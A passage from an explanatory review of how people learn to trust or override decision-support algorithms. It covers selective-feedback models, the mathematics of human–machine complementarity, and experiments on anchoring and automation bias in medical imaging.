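| Above 65% (p_W) | She recognises it | She may recognise it, or trust it for good |

Take the better program at a prevalence of 20%, and a doctor who starts at 60%. One cycle might run like this:

| What happens | Log-odds | Belief | Whom she follows next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 60% | The program |
| The program flags a patient, who has cancer | 0.66 | 66% | The program |
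| The program flags a patient, who has no cancer | −0.44 | 39% | Herself |
| She suspects cancer and so does the program; the patient has it | −0.19 | 45% | Herself |
| She suspects cancer but the program doesn't; the patient has none | 0.06 | 52% | The program |

One false alarm was enough to end her trust. But once she relied on herself, she began to see the program's correct all-clears, including one where she had been wrong, and two correct calls restored her trust. The next false alarm will end it again. Her log-odds that the program is better fall by an average of 4.3 per 100 patients while she trusts it and rise by 3.7 while she doubts it, so neither state can last.

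For her log-odds to stay within bounds over many years, their falls and rises must balance, so she follows the program for about 47% of patients and her own judgment for the other 53%. She is right 84.7% of the time, which is better than the 80% she achieves alone but well short of the 90% she would reach by always following the program. De Véricourt and Gurkan suggest that their results help to explain human–machine complementarity, but in this example the continual mix of following and overruling the program is only augmentation.

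Above p_B, the doctor eventually learns that the program is better, but the theorem guarantees this only in the long run. At a prevalence of 40%, a doctor who follows the program gains about 0.025 in log-odds per patient, so she needs nearly 200 patients to go from 50% to 99% confidence that it is better.

### How a worse machine can win lasting trust

A prevalence above 65% is rare in cancer screening but common in lending, where most applicants would repay. Suppose "acting" means granting a loan, 75% of applicants would repay, and the loan officer approves anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 75%. Suppose also that the accuracies are the same as before and that the program is the worse kind.

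While she follows the program, it approves 600 of every 1,000 applicants, and 525 of them repay. Her trust in the program grows if at least about 81% of the applicants it approves repay, and 87.5% do. She never learns that 225 of the 400 applicants it rejects would also have repaid. Her trust therefore grows even though she is right 70% of the time when she follows the program and would be right 80% of the time using her own judgment.

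If she instead starts out doubtful, or becomes doubtful after a run of early defaults, she decides for herself, sees how often the program would have rejected people who repay, and trusts it even less. The outcome depends on her starting belief and on luck. If her belief starts at 90%, the chance that it never falls below 50% is at least 76%, by a standard bound for random walks. If it never does, she ends up certain that the worse program is the better one, and this mistake, unlike the doctor's wavering, does not correct itself.

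### Mistrust, and errors that loom too large

One might blame an irrational dislike of machines for failures like these. De Véricourt and Gurkan add such a dislike in two ways.

In the first version, the doctor takes a weighted average of two probabilities of cancer, one based on her own opinion, with weight w, and one based on the program's call. For a middle range of w, all the results above still hold and p_B and p_W don't change. Mistrust only changes how confident she must be that the program is better before she lets it overrule her. If prevalence and the action threshold are both 50%, the middle range in the example runs from 40% to 57%. With a weight above 57%, she would overrule the program in every disagreement even if she were certain that it was better. Like the doctor who never listens, she would then learn whether the program is better but make no use of it.

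In the second version, she multiplies the downward step after each of the program's errors by a factor greater than 1. At a prevalence of 20%, a factor above about 2.06 ends the cycle. Even while she relies on herself, the program's occasional errors outweigh its correct calls, and she becomes permanently convinced that the better program is worse. For the loan officer, the same bias can help. A factor above 1.6 gives the visible defaults enough weight for her to recognise that the worse program is worse, and as long as the factor stays below 2.06, she also recognises the better one. If her employer trained her out of this bias, the risk of lasting misplaced trust would return.

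### When each needs the other

So far the doctor has had to choose between following the program and following her own judgment. De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider programs that are useful only when combined with her judgment. These are of two kinds, which can be called *alarm-prone* and *cautious*. An alarm-prone program catches nearly every cancer but raises many false alarms, so she should order a biopsy only if she suspects cancer and the program raises an alarm. A cautious program misses many cancers, but its alarms are almost always right, so she should order a biopsy if she suspects cancer or the program raises an alarm. She has to learn which kind she has before she can know how to combine its results with her judgment.

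She always recognises an alarm-prone program, but she may mistake a cautious one for an alarm-prone one. While she believes the program is alarm-prone, she orders biopsies only for patients it has flagged. An alarm-prone program flags more patients with cancer, and more without it, than a cautious one does, so every biopsy result strengthens her belief, whether or not it shows cancer. The small number of patients flagged is evidence against her belief, but she overlooks it because she orders no biopsies for the patients the program clears.

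For example, suppose the alarm-prone program has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, the cautious one has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, and the doctor has 0.8 for both. If the program is cautious and prevalence is below about 4%, she is certain to end up with the wrong belief. Above that, she may end up with either the right belief or the wrong one.

The wrong belief can lead the doctor to do more harm than she would with no program. At a prevalence of 20%, with a missed cancer again four times as bad as a needless biopsy, the doctor alone does 320 units of harm per 1,000 patients. If she correctly combines her opinion with the cautious program's output, she does 256. If she mistakes the program for the alarm-prone kind, she orders a biopsy only when she and the program both flag cancer, misses more than half of the cancers, and does 424.

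### The information in unchecked cases

All these failures depend on the doctor's treating an unchecked case as one that tells her nothing. But it does tell her something. When both she and the program think that a patient is healthy, they are probably both right, and such agreement is more common with a good program. At a prevalence of 20%, they agree on an all-clear for 58% of patients if the program is the better kind and for 46% if it is the worse kind. Each shared all-clear should therefore raise her log-odds by ln(0.58/0.46), or 0.23, almost as much as a confirmed alarm. (If she suspects cancer and the program doesn't, the case really is uninformative, because this happens with 16% of patients for either kind.)

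In the last appendix to *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan assume that she draws these inferences correctly. She then always learns the truth in the main model, at any prevalence. In the example, her drift while she follows the better program changes from −43 to +92 per 1,000 patients. She also learns the truth if she sees every outcome.

She also doesn't need to draw the inferences in full. De Véricourt and Gurkan let her give unchecked cases only a fraction ε of their proper weight, and they find that the failures disappear when ε is above a certain level. In the example, that level is about 0.32 for the doctor with the better program at 20% prevalence and about 0.34 for the loan officer with the worse program. Giving unchecked cases a third of their proper weight is therefore enough, or nearly enough, to avoid the failures.

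In the 2022 working-paper version of *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan wrote that their results highlight "fundamental limitations" in finding out whether machines decide better than experts. They rightly dropped the phrase from the published abstract, because their appendix shows that the limits come from how the supervisor learns. Even so, correct inference is demanding because she needs to know the prevalence, her own accuracy and the accuracy of both programs. A doctor who overrates herself will misinterpret the agreements.

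A hospital can make the inference unnecessary by finding out what happened to some of the patients whom the program cleared, for instance from later scans. At 20% prevalence, if the doctor simply adds those results to her biopsy results, the hospital must follow up about 200 of the 740 patients cleared in every 1,000 for her to come to trust the better program permanently. If she instead judges the program only on a random sample of all patients, both flagged and cleared, she will eventually learn whether it is better, whatever the size of the sample. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan similarly calls for people to learn from machines constantly instead of selectively.

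### Do people ignore what they cannot check?

Economists have studied this habit in experiments without machines. In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) had people choose repeatedly under uncertainty and showed them results filtered by those choices. The participants had all the data they needed to correct for the filter, yet almost none did so optimally, though simple rules of thumb corrected for part of it. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and took its average as the average for everyone. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect among people who learned about investments from other people's results.

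In psychology, by contrast, *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) reports that people who learned from selective feedback decided no worse afterwards. They filled in the outcomes they had not seen, using what they knew of the task. Three further experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* support the account that people store a case without feedback as if it had ended in the way they think most likely.

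A doctor who filled in the gaps this way would, while she trusted the program, record a cleared patient as healthy and count the all-clear as another success, rather than ignore the case or draw the correct inference. In the example, this would end her wavering over the better program at 20% prevalence. But it would also credit a worse program for cancers it had missed, and she could then come to trust that program permanently at any prevalence above about 38%, compared with 65% in the original model. If people do this, de Véricourt and Gurkan's main results understate the danger of misplaced trust and overstate the danger of endless doubt.

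Recent experiments with AI advisers have varied feedback directly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the student's own answer. In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The chatbot persuaded 95% of them in the fifth conversation if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

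Because these experiments took place at different times, the students might have differed in other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third, with 420 students, and randomly assigned who got feedback. This time, the last question was one the student had already answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students to abandon the right answer, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

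So without feedback, the chatbot had no more influence with a good record than with a bad one. This fits the idea that people learn little from unchecked cases, but the design also removed the clue that the doctor could use, because the chatbot agreed with each student on exactly two of the first four questions, whatever its record. Jones and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people did judge an adviser's quality without feedback. In one, people guessed the dates of historical events, and an adviser's wild guess could show that he knew little.

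*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found no learning in the aggregate when participants received AI recommendations without feedback. The recommendations were only qualitative, for example that someone was "more likely" to be over 21, so participants also had to guess how informative they were.

Full feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they left their number unchanged. On average, stated beliefs moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. When people did change their number, they moved it nearly as far as the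 rule implied, although this comparison leaves out the cases where they should have changed it but didn't. Some may have changed their minds slightly but rounded the change away. Still, a doctor who knows every outcome may learn much more slowly than the one in the model.

People may also learn the wrong thing from what they see. In five experiments with 1,351 participants, *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* found that people came to prefer the adviser who steered them towards the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. In medicine, this preference could lead people to choose a program that is usually right but sometimes misses a cancer over one that raises more false alarms but does less harm.

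None of these studies reproduces the doctor's whole situation. The experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues gave feedback on every case or on none, whereas the doctor's own choices determine which outcomes she sees. The experiments also did not test the prevalence thresholds, the model's most distinctive prediction.

### Reading an override

The doctor with the better program at 20% prevalence has no dislike of machines, and she follows the program whenever the evidence she counts favours it. Yet over the years she overrides it for about 14% of her patients, with no sign of stopping, and in 69% of those overrides the program was right and she was wrong. Her overrides look like *algorithm aversion*, a term researchers often use for a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that outperforms people. But people may override an algorithm because they have not learned how to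 use it, as de Véricourt says in the account by ESMT Berlin.

People may also override a machine for other reasons. They can be right to do so when they have private information, but *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) explains why they might do so wrongly even when they know the machine is better. In its model, low-skilled workers receive advice from an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, and they want to appear highly skilled. If they always followed the algorithm, any override would prove that a worker was highly skilled, so they would benefit from overriding it too. In equilibrium, they therefore override it some of the time, and more often when its signal is more uncertain. Showing them more outcomes would not help, because they already know that the algorithm is better.

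A drop in trust after a false alarm can't distinguish between these explanations, since someone who dislikes machines may react even more strongly to errors. A better test would follow up a random sample of cleared patients and show the results to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. If those doctors then overrode a good program less often than their colleagues, selective learning would be at least part of the cause. If they didn't, the cause could be dislike, reputation or the inertia that Biswas and colleagues observed.

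Designers could also change what the machine tells people. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), the algorithm tells a person which facts to use in making a prediction, rather than recommending a decision, and the person learns from repeated experience how to use them. The designer must weigh how informative a fact is against how far the person's interpretation of it will differ from the algorithm's, so the most informative facts are not always the best choice.

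## Theory: when a combination can beat both the person and the machine

The doctor in the last section was trying to find out whether the program was more accurate than she was. If she had found out and then followed the more accurate of the two for every patient, she would only have matched its accuracy. To do better than both, she must follow the program for some patients and her own judgment for others, and choose well between them.

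### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose she and a program each answer yes or no for the same 100 patients, without seeing each other's answers.

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The doctor scores 80 and the program 70. If the pair keeps every answer on which they agree, it is right for 60 patients and wrong for 10, which leaves 30 disagreements. Because the answer is yes or no, one of the two is right in each disagreement, so the pair can score at most 90. The doctor is right in 20 of the 30, so to beat her the pair must choose correctly in more than two-thirds of them. Choosing by coin toss would give a score of about 75, worse than the doctor alone.

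If the program were better than the doctor, with the 20 and the 10 swapped, she would fall far short of that two-thirds by mostly keeping her own answer. This fits the pooled finding that combinations gain mainly where people are better than the machine.

To beat its better member, the pair must make different errors and have a way to tell who is right in a given case. With the same scores of 80 and 70, the program might be right only for patients whom the doctor also gets right, and then the pair could never score above 80. If the two never erred on the same patient, the pair could score up to 100, and it would beat 80 by getting more than 30 of the 50 disagreements (60%) right. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces differences in errors to two sources. One party may have information that the other lacks, as when a radiologist has talked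 to the patient, or the two may process the same information differently.

Confidence can help to show who is right. Suppose the doctor is sure of her answer in 16 of the 20 disagreements that she gets right, and in only 2 of the 10 that the program gets right. If the pair keeps her answer when she is sure and takes the program's when she isn't, it gets 24 of the 30 right and scores 84. But if she were also sure in 8 of the 10 that she gets wrong, the same rule would get only 18 right and score 78. Private information can also show who is right. In Meehl's example, someone who knows that the professor has a broken leg knows to ignore the table that Friday.

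The ceiling of 90 holds only if nobody changes an answer that the person and the machine agree on, and sometimes they should. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI use independent evidence, and each detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, neither would ever treat anyone when acting alone. When both flag the same patient, the probability is 83.1%, so together they would treat.

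### How different the errors must be

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the errors of people and machines overlap. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and a statistical model then combined their answers in pairs. The people never saw the machines' answers, so the results show what a pair could gain if both answers were used ideally. A person who sees the machine's answer may gain less.

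In the model, each party gives every category a score, and the true category scores higher on average. Let a_H and a_M be how far the true category stands out for the human and the machine, in units of random noise, and let ρ be the correlation between their noise. If both are equally noisy, the strength r of the combined signal is given by

r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally strong parties this is 2a²/(1 + ρ), so the gain disappears as ρ approaches 1. In a yes-or-no task where each is right 80% of the time, the pair would be right 88% of the time if ρ were 0, 85% if it were 0.33, and just under 81% if it were 0.9.

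Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter definition of "complementarity" than the one used so far, requiring the person–machine pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people and machines, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A person can therefore do better paired with a machine than with another person, even if the machine is less accurate than she is.

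A combination can beat both the person and the machine only if the two are close in accuracy. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time in a yes-or-no task. Under the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues use in their theoretical analysis (0.33, 0.62 and 0.71), the machine must then be right between about 75% and 88% of the time. If the errors of people and machines were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between 66% and 98%.

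The experiment also shows how much it helps to include confidence. On the most distorted pictures, combining the answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding people's ratings of their own confidence (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, adding the machine's scores instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%.

Beating the better of the two working alone is an easier test. In the formula, r always exceeds the larger of a_H and a_M, except when the weaker signal is exactly ρ times as strong as the stronger one, in which case they are equal. This assumes that the combining rule uses the correct values for both strengths and the correlation. The statistical model learned these values from pictures with known labels, but a doctor rarely has a comparable record of her own performance and her program's.

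### Relying on each party where it is stronger

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask how a person must divide her reliance between herself and the machine to achieve complementarity. They sort cases into types and assume that the joint loss on each type depends only on the person's and the machine's separate losses and lies between them. The joint loss on each type is then a weighted average of the two, and the weight w on the person's loss can differ across types.

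In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the loss is how many grades they are off. The two types of patient are equally common.

| | Doctor alone | Program alone | Weight on doctor | Doctor with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor with the program beats both because she leans on the program for type 1 and on herself for type 2. If she swapped the weights, the average loss would be 0.80, worse than either alone. When the machine has the lower average loss, complementarity holds exactly when

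(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h)

Here a and h are the losses of the algorithm and the human on a given type, and A and H are their averages. The covariance on the right is large when the human relies on herself most on the types where the algorithm does worst relative to her. In the example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the gain over the algorithm alone is 0.05.

Complementarity is therefore impossible if w is the same for every type, or if one party is at least as good as the other on every type. It is still possible when both parties have higher losses on the same type. For example, if the doctor's losses were 1.48 and 0.02 and the program's were 0.53 and 0.47, the same weights would again give a combined loss of 0.45.

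A combination with constant weights cannot beat both the person and the machine if it averages their losses, but it can if it averages their predictions. If one estimate is 10 too high and the other 10 too low, their simple average is exactly right. The assumption that the joint loss lies between the two separate losses excludes this case, as well as the rare disease example, in which two weak pieces of evidence together do what neither could do alone.

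Donahue and colleagues also show that complementarity cannot benefit every type of patient. If the doctor with the program did better than the doctor alone on every type, the program would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and then the pair could not beat the program. In the example, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. They write in their introduction that some group always does worse. This is slightly too strong, because type 2 patients would do just as well as with the doctor alone if she relied entirely on her own judgment for them.

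The condition describes the pattern of reliance that would let the combination beat both the person and the machine. People may not follow this pattern, since they may not recognise the types, and their reliance may depend on how busy they are or how the screen presents the advice.

### Why well-calibrated probabilities are not enough

If the doctor and the program settle their disagreements by comparing probabilities, the result can be less accurate than either of them alone, even when both are calibrated. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the cases given a probability of 70%, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the probabilities of two or more calibrated forecasters into a yes or a no. They prove that a rule that is never less accurate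 than the least accurate forecaster, whatever the population of cases, must follow the same forecaster every time. The only substantive exception is that the rule may follow another forecaster who is completely certain, at 0% or 100%.

The method of their proof can produce a population that defeats the natural rule of following whoever is more confident:

| Patients | Cancer? | Doctor's probability | Program's probability |
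|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Yes | 70% | 100% |
| 30 | No | 70% | 40% |
| 20 | Yes | 100% | 40% |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom the doctor gives a 70% chance of cancer, 70 have it, and of the 50 to whom the program gives 40%, 20 do. The rule gives a yes for all 120 patients, because 70% is further from 50% than 40% is, and it is right for 90 of them. The doctor is also right for 90, and the program for 100. If we add another 120 patients with the doctor's and the program's probabilities swapped, each of them is right for 190 of the 240 (79%), but the rule is right for only 180 (75%). Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers as the rule.

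The rule fails because the doctor's 70% is correct across all the patients who receive it, but none of those patients has cancer when the program gives 40%. Anyone with a record of both forecasts and the outcomes would notice this, and could then be right every time in this population. Complete certainty is the exception because a calibrated forecaster who gives 100% is right in every such case, whatever the other's forecast. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other override only obvious errors. This arrangement carries no guarantee for real doctors, who are sometimes certain and wrong.

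The theorem is a worst-case result: for every rule that really combines the forecasts, there is some population in which the rule does worse than every forecaster, but such populations may be rare. The result also depends on scoring by the number of right answers. Under squared error, averaging the probabilities is never worse than the least accurate forecaster. The theorem also doesn't apply to a doctor who can look at the scan as well as the two probabilities, because she isn't following a rule that uses only the forecasts.

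### When the machine's quality is uncertain

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) examine a person who knows more than calibrated probabilities would tell her. She knows how accurate she is and how her forecasts and the machine's vary together. She does not know exactly how closely the machine's forecasts track the truth, because she can get forecasts easily but must wait for outcomes. They ask when she can use the machine in a way that lowers her mean squared error for every level of accuracy the machine might have.

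Let δ be the smallest covariance between the machine's forecast and the truth that she thinks possible, and γ the largest covariance between the machine's errors and her own. A guaranteed improvement exists exactly when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise)

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the machine must be better or the expert must be worse. An expert whose forecasts contain little noise can safely use only a machine whose errors hardly overlap with hers. Without uncertainty, the condition is much easier to meet, since almost any new information in the machine's forecast can help.

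Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which newer models have since overtaken. The correlation between the people's errors and the models' errors was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of this overlap may come from events that nobody could have foreseen. Prompts asking for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but no other prompt made either correlation negative. A positive correlation makes a guarantee harder to obtain. Without a guarantee, people may either gain or lose from using the machine.

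### What one party can add to the other

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures what a piece of information adds to someone's decisions. The measure is the best payoff anyone could achieve using both the decisions and the information, minus the best payoff from the decisions alone. In the table of 100 patients, if the doctor is right in two-thirds of disagreements whichever way she answers, the best rule is always to follow her, so the program's bare answer adds nothing to hers. Once her confidence is known, the program's answer adds 4 points. Her answer adds 10 points to the program's even without her confidence.

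The measure can also value a person's private information, by showing how much it adds to the AI's predictions. When Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, they found that radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of all five AI models they tested, and that each model added information to the reports. In a study of faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value and people's unaided judgements about 15%. Judgements made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so people failed to use much of the information in the AI's predictions.

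A machine with more to add does not automatically help more. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices before and after seeing the prediction of one of two equally accurate models. One model had more to add because it used two facts that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. That model reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. The advantage came from participants who also saw highlights marking the facts that supplied information people tended to miss (6.94 against 5.31). The averages imply that in the other groups the model with less to add helped slightly more.

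Amin and colleagues express this gap as an equation. For squared error and similar losses, the gain from a machine equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. Their main example of bad use is *correlation neglect*, treating advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what the person already knows.

Suppose a doctor's estimate is the average of four equally good clues, and a program's is the average of two. If both of the program's clues are among hers, its estimate adds no information. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts those two clues twice, and her mean squared error rises by 11%. If one of the program's clues is new to her, treating its estimate as independent lowers her error by 11%, but correct weighting would lower it by 20%. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a person who neglects correlation in this way always gains from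 the machine when overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, the machine harms her if it is weak but helps if it is strong. In all cases, if machines keep improving and people don't learn to use them better, the machine alone eventually does best.

People may also form their own opinions differently once they have a machine. In the table of 100 patients, the doctor's 80 right answers are fixed, but in the limited-attention model she may study a case less, or more, after seeing the machine's report.

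### Designing the machine for its user

The machine that is most accurate alone may not be the best partner. Suppose that, of 100 patients, a doctor is right about 95% of the 80 easy cases and 40% of the 20 hard ones, and that she hands all the hard ones to a program. Program X is right about 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and program Y about 60% and 90%. Alone, X gets 82 cases right and Y gets 66. Working with the doctor, the total is 86 with X and 94 with Y. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies people who decide whether to hand over a case based on what they can see of it. It proves that, as a partner for such a user, the best-designed machine can outperform the machine that is best alone by an arbitrarily large margin. Finding that design is computationally hard in general, but efficient methods exist for several broad classes of problem. In simulations, a designer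 who repeatedly adjusted the machine to the cases users handed over didn't always reach the best design but often came close.

A system could instead decide which cases go to the person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a system makes the fewest mistakes only if it can identify the cases in which the person is more likely to be right. It generally can't do this when the person has private information, because it must judge her by her accuracy averaged over the facts it lacks. A system that assigned the professor's Fridays would have no information about the broken leg, so it would give that Friday to the table like the rest.

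## Laboratory experiments: does seeing the machine's answer anchor judgement?

In experiments, people shift their judgements towards a machine's answer once they see it. Some shift is justified when the machine's answer is accurate, so an experimenter looking for anchoring has to show that people shift too far.

### Telling anchoring from good use of advice

When the answer is a number, there is a standard measure of the shift. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe it as the *weight of advice*:

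weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then revises this to 40% after seeing the machine's estimate of 50%, has moved halfway towards the machine and so given it a weight of 0.5. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the average squared error is V_P / (V_P + V_M), where V_P and V_M are the variances of the person's and the machine's errors. This optimal weight is 0.5 if the person and the machine are equally accurate. If the person is typically off by 10 points and the machine by 5, it is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. A person's weight on the machine suggests anchoring only if it is above the optimal weight.

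When the answer is a category, experimenters often deliberately give participants wrong advice and count how many follow it. But someone who sensibly trusts a machine that is right 90% of the time will also follow some of its wrong advice. The count means little unless other people, or the same people on another day, judge the same cases without the machine. Its meaning also depends on what the experimenters told participants about the machine's accuracy.

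Experimenters can also vary whether people see the machine's answer before or after forming their own. A person who applied Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in either order. If people end up closer to the machine when they see its answer first, something other than the evidence is affecting their judgement. They may be anchoring on whichever answer comes first, the machine's or their own. Or they may be saving effort. In the limited-attention model of Boyacı and colleagues, an early report changes how much study a case is worth, so order can matter even to someone with no bias.

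### More time, and a machine that people overrate

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as weekly study hours and past failures, along with a simple statistical model's prediction. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of the 36, the experimenters had reversed a correct prediction by the model.

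Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that people start from the machine's answer and need time to adjust away from it, as Tversky and Kahneman had proposed. But people can also read more of the facts in 25 seconds. That would help even someone who had never seen a prediction, and the experiment had no group without predictions for comparison.

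The second experiment did. It assigned 479 people to five groups and gave each person 40 cases. The model used only seven of the ten facts and was right 60% of the time. The last column below covers the cases where the model was wrong and its confidence was low.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, machine wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
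| Machine, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Machine, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Machine, more time when it is unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if sure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with its confidence shown | 25 if unsure, 10 if sure | 61.9% | 43.8% |

In the last column, the first and fourth groups had the same cases and the same 25 seconds, and seeing the wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. This is clear over-reliance, but it need not be anchoring. The experimenters had told everyone that the machine was 85% accurate and had chosen practice cases to match that rate. Someone who believed them should follow the machine unless she is more than about 85% sure of her own answer. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because the gains from the machine's right answers roughly offset the losses from its wrong ones.

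Extra time on doubtful cases was almost useless as a remedy by itself. Accuracy rose only when the screen also showed whether the machine's confidence was low or high. No group saw this label without the time scheme, so the label alone may explain the improvement. The scheme also made people less likely to follow the machine when it was confident. In those cases, people who got 10 seconds and no label followed it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups with equal or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people underrated the machine because they spent extra time only on its weakest predictions.

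### The same X-rays in two orders

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An image classifier estimated the probability of each finding, and a red triangle marked any with a probability of 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

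Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who answered first reported 65%. With so few participants, this gap could be chance (p = 0.07). The findings close to the 60% cut-off provide better evidence. An estimate of 62% is hardly more informative than one of 58%, and the radiologists could see the number as well as the triangle. Yet those who saw the output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and only 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. Those who answered first reported 40% and 25%. They almost never revised their answers, so their 15-point gap must mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The remaining 13 points or so are close to a direct measure of the triangle's influence beyond the information it gave. The triangle may have worked by drawing attention, though, since anyone with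 33 boxes to consider will look harder at the marked ones. Nearly all of the effect came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

The radiologists who answered first revised 70 of their 10,560 answers. That was about 5% of the answers on which they and the classifier disagreed. The classifier was right 94% of the time and the radiologists 90%, so they would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more often. They seem to have anchored on their own first answers, or been reluctant to reopen a finished case.

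Order effects vary between experiments. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier study with lay participants in which answering before seeing the machine's answer improved predictions slightly, and another in which order made no difference. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI-written summary and a set of user reviews, in either order. The summary moved their opinions more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Everyone read the same material, so its content can't explain the difference.

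A machine's answer is also not always a stronger anchor than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who assessed mammograms after either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

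### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used planted errors to test radiologists for automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, while seeing grades they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes are from a Radiological Society of North America release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

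| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap compares mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so it combines the help from the first with the harm from the second. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right with no suggestions, the right ones added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the system was simulated, so the radiologists were responding to supposed AI advice and not to a working product.

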